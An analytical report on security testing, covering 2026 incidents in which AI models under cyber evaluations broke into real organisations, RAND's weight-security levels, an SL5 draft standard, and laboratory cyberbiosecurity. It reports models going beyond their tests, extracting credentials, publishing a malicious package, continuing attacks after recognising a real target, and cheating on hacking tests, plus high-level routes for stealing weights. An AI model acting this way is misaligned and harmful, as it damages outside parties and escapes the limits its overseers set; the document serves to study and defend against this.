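AI testers can leave behind a way into a system, as human testers probably did with the web shell in CISA's 2024 case. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring the hacking ability of models from OpenAI and another developer. According to OpenAI (2026), the other developer's model left a login credential where anyone could find it, and OpenAI's model found and used it. This happened within about three days, so even a careful clean-up after the test would have come too late.

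A thief could use the final report until the faults it describes are fixed, so the organisation should limit who has a copy and ask the testers to delete theirs once the repairs are done. But if every copy is deleted, the next testers will find it harder to check whether an old weakness has come back.

Tests can also harm staff. A fake email about a pay rise or an exposure to a virus may work very well as a test, but people who feel tricked may trust the next real safety message less. If managers punish those who clicked, employees will learn to hide their mistakes. Most users failed to report CISA's fake ransomware, and fear of blame would probably make reporting even rarer. Managers can learn what they need from the number of people who clicked, without seeing their names.

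When many clients use the same testing company, there is also a risk that one mistake will affect them all at once. Suppose five developers each hire a different company, and each company has a 2 percent chance a year of making a serious mistake that affects all its clients. If the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five developers are affected in the same year is about 1 in 300 million. If they share one company, it is 2 percent, although the average number of affected developers is the same in both cases.

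### Tests of AI models that harmed outsiders

In 2026, isolation failed in several cyber evaluations run by four AI developers. These evaluations measure how well a model can hack, not how secure the developer is. The model is usually told to break into a simulated company and find a hidden piece of text. Developers often remove some of the model's safeguards to see what it can do without them, which makes good isolation essential.

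| Developer and test | What its models did outside the test | How the developer found out | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, its own test | Broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, mainly on 11–13 July | Its own security alert on 19 July, linked to Hugging Face the next day | 21 July |
| Anthropic, with the testing company Irregular | Broke into three organisations, the earliest case dating from April | An audit on 23–24 July | 30 July |
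| OpenAI, with Irregular | Broke into a real website | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta, with Irregular | Broke into an outside service | Irregular told it | Early August |
| Google, with Irregular | Entered three companies' systems in May | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

The Hugging Face break-in was separate from the others. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's AI agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

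OpenAI had warnings before the main attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service. Security staff repaired it and the evaluations resumed, but the leaders handling the problem did not understand what the agents had been doing. A test's rules should therefore cover when it may restart after an accident, as well as when it must stop.

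OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own runs, and it found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, where the model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems and gave the model a security company's credentials. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

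Spot checks would probably have missed this. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,006 records at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 to have a 95 percent chance. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have been much easier, and Anthropic says careful checks of this kind before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

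Monitoring can work when it is set up to detect the right signs. AISI had deliberately given its test agents internet access, and its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began. AISI contained the activity within about an hour. By contrast, Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case.

Less is known about the harm at Meta and Google. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) quotes Meta as saying that its model exploited a weakness in an outside service. A report relayed in Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network* says the model also changed the other company's internal systems, which Meta's quoted statement doesn't mention. According to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, Google said that its model, Gemini,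 stopped in all three cases and that Google had made sure the companies knew. Google said it saw no need to tell the public because its safety measures had worked. This overstates how well they worked, since Gemini had already entered the three companies' systems.

Outside experts were harsher. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said many security people would see Anthropic's mistake as sloppy. They also quote a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, who called the breaches negligence. Another expert pointed out that Anthropic found its cases only because it looked. The number of similar accidents elsewhere is therefore unknown.

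### What went wrong at Irregular

Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, tests AI models for the leading developers. It has about 35 employees and is one of the few organisations with the skills for this work, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, which relays reporting by the American broadcaster CNBC. Its clients' models had been told they had no internet access, but an error in the test setup had left it on. In one test, the made-up target had the same name as a real website.

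Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its engineers normally check invented names against real ones and that this check missed a little-known site. Clients usually want results within 48 to 72 hours. The attacks happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring tools were little help because they flag all suspicious activity, and a hacking test is full of it. Irregular says it has since turned off the affected test, begun reviewing more of the models' actions by hand and set up a team to challenge the company's assumptions about safety.

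These points explain why the attacks were hard to spot among the records, but not why nobody noticed that the internet connection was on. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure and said that the fix was simple and took less than a day. If the fix was that quick, almost all of the delay came from not knowing about the fault.

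Irregular also says all its clients' disclosures stem from one issue in a single test scenario. That fits the case where a real website had the same name as the invented target. It fits Anthropic's account less well, because Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios. The common cause seems to have been the open internet connection, a broader fault than an unlucky name.

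Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the public should see these cases as a failure to manage a supplier rather than as four developers losing control of four models. Constantin is right about the cause, and this makes the Irregular cases less alarming as evidence about the models. The argument doesn't apply to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened in OpenAI's own test. The developers also share some responsibility for the supplier's mistake, since any of them could have checked the connection.

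Sharing a vendor did have one advantage. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case. With four separate vendors, the other developers might have taken much longer to find out. The public learned more slowly. In early August, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), and Google's case became public six weeks later.

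### Hiring an AI agent as a tester

Security companies now sell penetration tests in which AI agents do much of the testing. A research organisation could have an agent repeat the same attack after every repair, whereas a human team might come back once a year. The 2026 incidents also suggest that agents can find basic weaknesses like those that let CISA's testers take over whole networks. Anthropic's models got in through flaws such as weak passwords, and Irregular says that most leading models would have found its accidental target easy to exploit. These incidents do not show how an agent would perform against a well-defended organisation.

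An AI agent hired to test security is harder to isolate than a model in an evaluation because it has to attack real systems. It needs access to the client's network but must be blocked from all others.

Clear instructions should help keep AI agents within the limits of a test, but they may not be enough. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if they had been told exactly which systems they could attack. AISI told its agents which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not, but it did not explain what they could do on the open internet. It identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Gallagher and colleagues also report a study by the AI company Dreadnode, which found that leading models routinely cheat on hacking tests and that telling them not to does not reliably stop them.

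Relying on an agent to stop by itself would also be unwise. One of Anthropic's older models kept attacking after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. A newer model correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, but then dismissed the idea. The newest one stopped when it saw evidence that the target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

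Limits on the agent are safer when they are enforced outside it. A firewall that the agent can't change can restrict it to addresses the client has approved. This also makes monitoring simpler, because any attempt to contact another address is a reason to stop the test, and the SOC doesn't need to judge whether an attack looks legitimate. The client can give the agent accounts that expire when the test ends, and a person can approve each action that would change data or might crash a system. These limits make the test slower and less like a real attack. Lahav and AISI have both argued that some tests of a model's hacking ability need controlled internet access to be realistic, but an organisation testing its own network can usually do without it.

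Agents are also poorly suited to some tests. An analysis by the Cloud Security Alliance, which Gallagher and colleagues cite, found that OpenAI's agents ran thousands of commands in the Hugging Face attack, many of them clumsy or pointless, and made little effort to hide. Catching such an agent does not show that a SOC would catch a patient spy. Thousands of commands could also disrupt an old fan controller, so a laboratory that uses an agent should keep it off the network that runs the building and have it attack the copy on the bench.

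## AI developers, their evaluators and their suppliers

A developer usually has many copies of a model's weights, and a thief needs to steal only one of them. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection. While training a model, the developer regularly saves unfinished versions. Researchers load finished models to study or adjust them. Employees use models inside the company, sometimes through assistants connected to its code. Customers send requests over the internet to machines that run the model. Some customers also run a model on their own computers, where the developer can no longer see what happens to the file.

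A developer can guard its main copy of a model's weights well and still lose the model because someone left another copy on a test server. Large companies make this kind of mistake too. RAND cites a 2023 case in which AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. Testers could therefore ask for a list of every copy of the weights and then search the network for copies that aren't on it. Because developers can't control access to copies they don't know about, RAND recommends that they keep all copies in a few monitored places from SL2 upwards.

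### The 38 routes to the weights

RAND's researchers found 38 methods of stealing AI model weights and sorted them into nine categories. They included a method if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The last column of the table shows what testers could try under ordinary rules of engagement, which forbid bribery, threats and attacks on other companies' systems.

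| Category | Routes | Example | What testers could try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that lacks an update | Most of it |
| Using someone's login | 4 | Tricking a researcher into giving up a password | Most of it |
| Breaking the login system itself | 4 | A hidden weakness built into a security product | Only flaws they can find in the time |
| Going around the login system | 3 | A second, less protected copy of the weights | All of it |
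| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Rebuilding part of a model from its answers | Most of it |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that a computer gives off | Some, with special equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Getting past a door lock, or an armed break-in | Locks and doors, but no violence |
| Suppliers | 3 | Malicious code in a package the developer uses | Only what the supplier permits |
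| Recruiting or pressuring people | 5 | Bribing an engineer, or planting a job candidate | Only the result, by starting with an employee's access |

Strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. Suppose a developer stops 90 percent of attacks in each of nine categories, and an attacker tries one attack from each. If the outcomes are independent, all nine attacks fail about 39 percent of the time. Making one category perfect raises that to 43 percent, while stopping 99 percent of attacks in every category raises it to 91 percent. A developer that tests only its software each year may be improving a part of its security that is already good enough.

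RAND's experts also estimated which attackers could use each route against an average technology company with basic security. For eight of the 38 routes, only OC4 or OC5 operations, the two grades that states can mount, had a realistic chance of success. Commercial testers will rarely be able to imitate those operations. Many of the other routes are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The break-in at LastPass, which makes a password manager, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

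### RAND's main protective measures

For the middle levels, RAND mostly advises developers to reduce what attackers can target. At SL3, a developer sharply reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, and those who remain work through simple software that makes copying hard. The developer also requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, monitors staff for unusual behaviour, and places decoys that honest employees would have no reason to open.

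The experts disagreed about how many people should keep access to model weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They agreed far more about confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area, so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. In mid-2024, RAND considered this a major improvement but not ready for everyday use.

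SL3 also calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. If two independent layers each stop nine in ten attackers, one in 100 gets through both. But if the same administrator's account controls both layers, an attacker only needs to steal that account to get past them. Testers are more likely to notice such a shared weakness if they can see the system's design, and RAND wants the outside team at SL3 to have that access.

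| Level | Security testing that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Reviews by the developer's own security staff |
| SL2 | Compulsory outside reviews, and a programme for outsiders to report flaws |
| SL3 | Continuous penetration testing, including of buildings; a well-funded, elite outside red team that sees designs and code and also tests what an insider could do |
| SL4 | Repeated attempts to get the weights out, both automated and by hand; testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies |
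| SL5 | An active search for serious flaws that nobody else has found |

Developers can hire outside testers before they reach SL3. In a newsletter about the report, RAND listed third-party red-team exercises among the steps developers could take right away, alongside cutting access and setting up programmes against insider threats.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

A file of several terabytes takes time to copy, and a developer can keep it on a few servers. But a training method may be short enough to explain in a brief conversation, and the people who use it have to know it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism, which underlies nearly all current language models and could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

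They count 44 routes to a developer's methods. Most also apply to weights, but six are new:

- asking former employees
- drawing information out of current ones in conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away

Few of these would show up on the systems that a SOC watches.

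The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets among groups so that no one knows more than their work requires. If a developer has ten important methods, a spy who wants them all needs to recruit only one person when every researcher knows all ten, but ten people when each researcher knows only one. Each additional approach also adds a risk that somebody will report it.

Limiting what research groups share can slow progress, because researchers often advance by combining ideas from different groups. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce these limits at the second of their five levels, where staff share information informally on a need-to-know basis. The third level adds formal compartments and bans personal devices for AI research. At the fourth, encryption separates the groups and the developer restricts foreign travel. The fifth forbids remote work on the protected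 methods, bars staff from working in more than one of the top compartments, and includes living quarters on site.

The experts behind these levels agreed that compartments are valuable and that insiders are a danger. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most from intelligence work thought them essential. This may be because the two groups were used to different attackers. Only 20 people took part, so the levels are a reasonable starting point for discussion rather than a measured scale.

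A developer also has to consider how soon rivals might discover a method independently. If they are likely to do so within six months, a secure building that takes two years to construct won't protect it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might sensibly guard its weights at the fourth level and its methods only at the second.

Testers can check how well an organisation protects its know-how without learning the real secrets. Managers could give each group a different version of a harmless false detail, then have a tester pose as a recruiter or talk to researchers at a conference. If the tester hears one of the versions, the managers know which group it came from. The fourth level includes planting false information to trace leaks, as well as separate security assessments and red-team exercises for every compartment, so ten compartments would need ten of each.

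### The first draft of an SL5 standard

RAND outlined SL5 but didn't provide a detailed standard that a developer could build to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began one in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, which wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Security chiefs and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the standard, but according to the paper, this doesn't mean that the contributors endorse everything in it.

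This version, numbered 0.1, covers mainly what a developer must begin years ahead, such as constructing buildings and influencing the design of chips.

| Area | Main requirements | What the drafters don't yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection to outside networks; weights stay in isolated "enclaves", each in one building, with a limit on outgoing data | How low to set the limit; whether long-distance links between sites can be made safe |
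| Buildings | Rooms built like those for American classified material, normally without windows and with no wireless devices | How much shielding is needed; whether a company's own certification means much |
| Chips | AI chips that run only approved code, shut out the computer they sit in and resist tampering | Whether such chips will exist in time |
| Staff | Five grades of vetting; nobody is ever alone in the most secure rooms | Whether a private company can vet people well enough |
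| Supplies and data | Hardware inspections; checks on all outside data before it enters | How to detect data that a skilled attacker has poisoned |

The limit on outgoing data is perhaps the most important measure, because it should work even if nobody notices the thief. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and a written answer of about 750 words takes up five kilobytes. If the enclave may send out one megabyte a second, it can deliver 200 such answers a second, but a thief using the whole connection could copy the weights in 23 days. At ten kilobytes a second, the theft would take more than six years, but the enclave could deliver only two answers a second. Stealing a rougher copy a quarter of the size would still take about 19 months at that rate.

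The lower limit might suit a model that works on research inside the company and sends out brief results, but it would be unworkable for a chatbot with millions of users. RAND's experts debated such limits heatedly. Some called them incredibly useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Both sides may have a point, because a limit's usefulness depends on how much the model has to send out. Thiergart and colleagues say developers need other controls if a model's outputs aren't much smaller than its weights.

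The limit is also easy to test. The developer can give testers full control of a machine inside the enclave and see how quickly they can send out a large marker file. The result doesn't depend on how well the SOC performs that day. Testers should also try other ways out, including the encrypted drives that people carry out when data is too large for the connection, because a drive can be lost or stolen.

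### Who checks that a developer meets the standard

Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies its secure rooms. In government, an official body certifies such rooms. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance and leave the question open.

It probably provides little. The chief security officer is responsible for the rooms and may have promised the board that they will be ready on time. Even an honest officer may overlook a fault in a design they approved.

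The draft requires developers to test whether data can be taken out of the enclaves, but lets them choose how often. They must also check a sample of new AI chips to see that the security features work. None of the draft's ten groups of controls covers security assessments, and it doesn't require an outside red team to attack the finished system. This gap may be temporary, because the authors say that most controls from existing high-security standards are also necessary and plan to add detailed links to them. RAND's SL5 already requires an outside red team, because it includes everything from the lower levels and SL3 requires one.

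The draft has other gaps that its authors acknowledge. It has no measures specifically against an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research, although many defences against spies would help. It also covers using a model inside the company but not offering it to the public, because the secure network has no internet connection. The authors chose this because they have in mind a developer whose AI does much of the company's research and whose most valuable model might never be put on sale. A developer that sold access to the same model would need a second, less isolated system for customers, which would be the natural target for a thief.

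### How secure developers are now

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, found that security varied across the industry. Some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminal gangs and insiders, which is roughly what SL3 is for, while others had made no public commitment. Research suggested that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

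The same review identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025. This is compatible with RAND's count of at least one permanently leaked leading model, because a leak need not involve a break-in. Meta had given its model to approved researchers before a copy appeared online. The lack of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because state attacks often stay secret.

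Other evidence is older or indirect. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time people to a few dozen and would soon double. He had left Anthropic in 2022 and was describing the team from outside. The growth was real progress from a very low start, but an OC5 operation has about 1,000 people.

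OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of unreleased models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Other outsiders could send requests to the models but never received the weights. That rule is sensible, but it means OpenAI also depends on Microsoft's security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that intruders got into Microsoft's email systems. Nothing suggests that they reached any weights, but emails can contain passwords and descriptions of how systems connect.

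Anyone can read these claims, but an outsider would need a test to check them.

| Claim | What it rests on | An outside test that would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are protected against criminals and insiders | Some developers' public commitments | Give testers a researcher's account and see whether they can copy a marker file |
| Only one partner receives unreleased weights | OpenAI's statement of October 2023 | Search for other copies, and test the partner's systems with its permission |
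| The security team is much larger | Ladish's account in 2024 | See whether the SOC notices a red team, and how soon it acts |
| Secure rooms meet the SL5 draft | A certificate from the company's own security staff | Have testers from outside the company try to get in and take something out |

The evidence allows only a rough estimate. Leading developers have probably put most SL1 and SL2 measures in place, since many of RAND's experts understood that these were already common. Some are aiming for SL3, but a commitment doesn't show that they have reached it. No developer is likely to be at SL5, because the task force that includes their security staff is planning for 2028 at the earliest.

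When an AI developer says only that an outside team tested its security, readers learn little about the test. The developer could say more without helping an attacker. It could publish who did the testing, how long the test lasted, which kinds of system were in scope, whether the testers started with inside access, and whether they reached a marker file stored beside the model weights. It needn't describe the route they took.

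### Evaluators, data suppliers and others with access

A developer's secrets also pass through much smaller organisations, such as evaluators, who test unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards removed. If evaluators use a model over the internet, a thief who steals their login can use it too, until the developer closes the account. This is less serious than losing the weights, but the thief could use the model's answers to train another model to copy some of its abilities. The thief could also read the evaluator's notes on which dangerous tasks the model performs well and which requests get past its safeguards.

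RAND says that at SL3 a developer's suppliers should be about as secure as the developer itself. Few small companies can afford this. Having one person watch for attacks at all hours takes at least five employees, because there are 168 hours in a week and staff take holidays and get sick. Irregular, the company behind several of the evaluation accidents of 2026, has about 35 employees, so this would take one in seven of them.

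Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's report on protecting weights, and Irregular's chief technology officer contributed to the SL5 draft. The company still left open the internet connection that led to those accidents.

One solution is for evaluators to work on the developer's machines, so that neither the model nor the results leave. The developer's security operations centre can then monitor the evaluators, but the developer also controls what they see and can end their access. An evaluator who plans to publish unfavourable results may not want to depend on the developer. A compromise would be to keep the model with the developer and the evaluator's notes on a separate system that the developer can't read.

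Companies that supply or label training data rarely need to see a model's weights. But the instructions they receive may reveal what a developer is trying to teach its next model, and anyone who can change their work may be able to plant a hidden behaviour in that model. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data held in a separate area until it passes automatic checks, with people reviewing anything suspicious. They admit that no current method reliably catches a sophisticated attacker's data. Testers can submit data with a harmless hidden trigger and see whether the developer catches it.

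Software suppliers are the best-documented danger. In December 2022, attackers got a malicious package into software used by PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported what it called the first known attack campaign against computers running AI work. RAND cites both cases, along with an attack on the American retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. In each case, an organisation that was careful with its own code could still have been exposed through someone else's.

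Sites that host models and data, such as Hugging Face, are attractive targets because one break-in can affect many customers. A developer that hosts only published models there loses little if someone copies them, but it could lose much more if an intruder swapped a file for a tampered one that thousands of people then downloaded. Users can protect themselves by checking each file against a digital signature that the developer publishes elsewhere.

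Academic groups may receive a model for research before the public does, as they did with one of Meta's models. Few British universities limit access to university-owned devices, so a developer should assume that any weights it gives to a university could end up on a personal laptop. Most researchers don't need the weights, because they can send requests to a model that stays with the developer. Those who study a model's internal workings need more than its answers, but they could work inside the developer's secure network, with less freedom to publish.

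A developer can test many of these weak points at once with an assumed-breach exercise that starts from an evaluator's login or a supplier's update. The exercise shows how much damage a breach at the smaller organisation could do, without attacking that organisation. It doesn't show how likely a breach is, so the smaller organisation also needs its own test. The SL5 draft would require developers to extend their suppliers' security requirements to those suppliers' subcontractors. This is useful only if somebody checks that the requirements are met, because a small labelling company may sign whatever terms its biggest customer sends.

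### Is SL5 worth attempting?

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls securing weights against top-tier attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If those experts are right, a developer could spend billions on security and slow its research without stopping a leading state from stealing the model.

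Parts of the plan also lie outside a developer's control. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for some protections that the draft wants the AI chip to provide itself, and that chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks. A private company can't vet staff as a government can, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor them. Strict rules may drive good researchers to a rival with weaker ones, which would leave the public no safer.

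Those who want SL5 mostly accept these difficulties and conclude that companies can't reach it alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers tell the government how they protect their weights, with stricter rules as models become more dangerous. It says that developers may need help from intelligence agencies at the highest security levels. RAND also expected SL5 to require such help. A government could vet staff, warn companies about particular spies and supply encryption equipment that they can't normally buy.

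New hardware might also reduce the sales that developers give up for security. *AI Security Priorities* proposes modules that protect weights in hardware, and RAND recommended something similar in 2024. If these work, a developer might be able to serve customers from a highly protected system. RAND said that this still needed research, so the work is worth funding, but developers can't rely on it yet.

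Government help has limits too. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. A government that guards a company's most powerful model would also be well placed to take control of it, which people may fear as much as theft by a foreign state. A national programme would protect only that country's developers.

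The task force argues, more modestly, that developers should prepare for SL5 now and decide later whether they need it. Suppose early preparation costs $200 million and there is a 20 percent chance that a developer will need SL5. The preparation is worth the money if it would prevent more than $1 billion in harm when needed. It is easy to believe that the theft of a model that could do most of a developer's research would cause that much harm. But this assumes that SL5 would work. If it had only an even chance of preventing the theft, the harm prevented would have to exceed $2 billion.

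Testing whether it works would be difficult. A commercial red team can check that the outgoing limit holds and that the doors lock, but only a few governments could imitate an OC5 operation. If one of them tested a developer, it would learn how to break in, and the developer would have to trust it to report every weakness instead of keeping one for its own use.

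## Pathogen laboratories, DNA synthesis companies and holders of biological data

Pathogen laboratories have one advantage over AI developers, because nobody can download a virus sample. But computers often control a laboratory's doors, freezers and airflow, and its data is as easy to copy as any other organisation's. Cyberbiosecurity is the protection of biological materials, data and equipment against cyberattacks.

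In *Cyberbiosecurity in high-containment laboratories*, Crawford, Bobrow and colleagues (2023) used asset-impact analysis, a method from the standards agency NIST, to work out what could go wrong if an attacker got into each of a laboratory's systems. They used published literature to list the systems that research, diagnostic and vaccine-making laboratories commonly use. For each system, they considered how it might connect to a network, what it was worth to the laboratory and the public, and what would happen if an outsider could read it, alter it or stop it working. They sorted the possible harms into those affecting workers, public health, security, scientific progress and finances.

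The researchers did not test any laboratory. They assumed well-connected equipment, such as a freezer that reports its temperature online, although many laboratories still own offline freezers. They excluded laboratories that keep live animals and gave no figures for how likely each loss was. Their results are therefore a good list of things to check, but don't show how exposed real laboratories are.

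### What an intruder could do with each system

Most of the consequences below come from Crawford and colleagues. They wrote little about remote maintenance, so that row is mainly inference.

| System | If an outsider can read it | If an outsider can alter it | If it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building controls | Learns how the rooms and airflow work | Air may flow from dangerous rooms towards safer ones | Work stops and stored samples may warm up |
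| Access control | Learns who enters and when | An accomplice can walk in | Electronic doors may trap staff inside |
| Freezers and inventory | Learns which pathogens are there and where | A theft goes unnoticed, or a worker opens a dangerous sample without the right protection | Irreplaceable samples spoil |
| Instruments | Sees unpublished results | Patients get wrong diagnoses, or a faulty vaccine passes its checks | Diagnoses and research are delayed |
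| Data records | Gets unpublished sequences, protocols and patients' details | Researchers draw false conclusions | A unique dataset may be lost for good |
| Remote maintenance | Learns how the equipment is set up | Changes settings on whatever the supplier services | Repairs take longer |

False information is often more dangerous than an outage. If the ventilation screen goes blank, staff know something is wrong and can leave, but they will keep working if it shows normal pressure while air is leaking out of the room.

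The risks also depend on the type of laboratory. Diagnostic laboratories tend to be more automated than research laboratories, and an outage during an epidemic can delay treatment and disease tracking. Research laboratories usually belong to a university and share its network, so an attack on another department may reach them. Some vaccine makers grow weakened live pathogens and rely on networked equipment to keep growing conditions within safe limits.

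### What locks, filters and spare copies can still prevent

Crawford and colleagues found few ways to obtain a dangerous sample through a cyberattack. A thief still has to reach the freezer or intercept a shipment. An ordinary key lock on the freezer will stop a thief even if an accomplice controls every badge reader in the building. A digital passcode lock may depend on the same computers as the doors. If one server controls three laboratory doors and the freezer, an intruder on that server can open all four.

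Filters keep trapping particles when a control computer fails, as long as air passes through them. Safety cabinets, the partly enclosed workspaces where staff handle pathogens, also protect staff by drawing air inwards, but this requires power, and even slight changes in the room's airflow can weaken the protection. Most cabinets aren't connected to the internet, but Crawford and colleagues cite one model that staff can monitor through an app. A cheap mechanical pressure gauge beside the door lets staff check the reading on the screen. Mechanical door releases reduce the risk of people being trapped.

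Data has no comparable physical protection, so an attacker who gets past the digital safeguards can read or change it. An offline backup lets the laboratory restore a dataset, and stored samples let it repeat some measurements, but neither can make a stolen protocol secret again. A laboratory with sound locks and filters should probably have testers spend much of their time on its data, even though an attack on the fans sounds more serious.

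Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of AI model weights by years, but they do almost nothing to stop the theft of a genetic sequence. A coronavirus genome has about 30,000 letters and fits in a text file of about 30 kilobytes. At ten kilobytes a second, a thief could send it out in three seconds, so the laboratory has to control who can open the file.

### Known attacks on biological research

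| Attack | What is established | What is uncertain or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Turla, discovered in 2014 | Hackers stole intellectual property from drug companies and research organisations | What they did with it |
| NotPetya at the drug company Merck, 2017 | Malware that was not aimed at Merck stopped production of several drugs and vaccines | The cost, which Crawford and colleagues put at $1.4 billion and others at nearly $1 billion |
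| COVID-19 vaccine research, 2020 | British, American and Canadian agencies publicly accused a group that they linked to Russian intelligence | Russia denied involvement, and the agencies did not establish publicly what the hackers took |
| Oxford University's structural biology division, 2021 | Hackers got into laboratory systems and showed that they could control pumps and disable a pressure alarm | Whether they meant to cause physical damage |
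| European Medicines Agency, leak in 2021 | Hackers altered and leaked documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | The motive, which investigators suspected was to spread misinformation |
| "Tardigrade", 2021 | BIO-ISAC, the industry's warning centre, reported malware at vaccine and drug manufacturers | Whether it was new and unusually advanced |

The Oxford case is the closest to an attack on a high-containment laboratory's fans, but it happened in an ordinary laboratory. It shows that outsiders can take control of laboratory equipment remotely, but not that they could cause an outbreak. None of the six attacks is known to have released a pathogen, and Crawford and colleagues found no public record of a cyberattack corrupting a high-containment laboratory's inventory. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, as it is for AI weights.

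Merck suffered large financial losses from an attack that did not target it specifically. Patients still got their vaccines because other manufacturers and a US government stockpile covered the shortage. An attack on the only laboratory in a region that can diagnose a particular disease might do more harm, even with much smaller financial losses.

BIO-ISAC described the Tardigrade malware as sophisticated and able to change its own code. Other analysts who examined a sample identified it as Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for security testers that criminals often misuse. The disagreement affects which defences make sense, because custom malware would suggest a state operation, whereas an ordinary ransomware gang could obtain Cobalt Strike. A laboratory should plan for attacks by ransomware gangs in either case, but this incident is weak evidence that states are building special malware for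 biology.

The leak from the European Medicines Agency closely resembled the scenario Johns Hopkins later used in its table-top exercise, in which hackers altered a vaccine company's documents. The alterations added to the harm of the theft, because once readers knew that some of the stolen vaccine documents had been changed, they had to work out which ones they could trust.

### How little anyone has measured

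Most publications about these risks contain no new measurements. A 2026 scoping review of cyberbiosecurity in laboratories screened 47 records and kept 30, of which 17 were literature reviews and only two were primary studies of how to put protections into practice. The review did not count how many publications measured whether an attack worked. Two is the closest available figure, but it may be too high because researchers can study how a control is installed without attacking it.

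The review also understates how much has been written about high-containment laboratories. It reports that eight of the 30 articles mentioned them and gives this as 2.6 percent, but the correct figure is about 27 percent.

Tia Pope of North Carolina A&T State University reached a similar conclusion about the evidence in a paper for a 2026 IEEE workshop. Of the 59 relevant publications Pope identified, about 90 percent were conceptual papers or reviews. The two surveys probably overlap, so they don't independently confirm each other.

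There is good evidence that an intruder could interfere with laboratory equipment. Manufacturers sell equipment that connects to networks, and the Oxford hackers took control of some. There is very little evidence about how often this happens or how many laboratories are vulnerable. Twenty reviews that cite the Oxford break-in still provide evidence of only one incident. Weak claims can also come to seem established as authors repeat them. For example, the 2026 scoping review lists Tardigrade as an advanced threat without mentioning the dispute.

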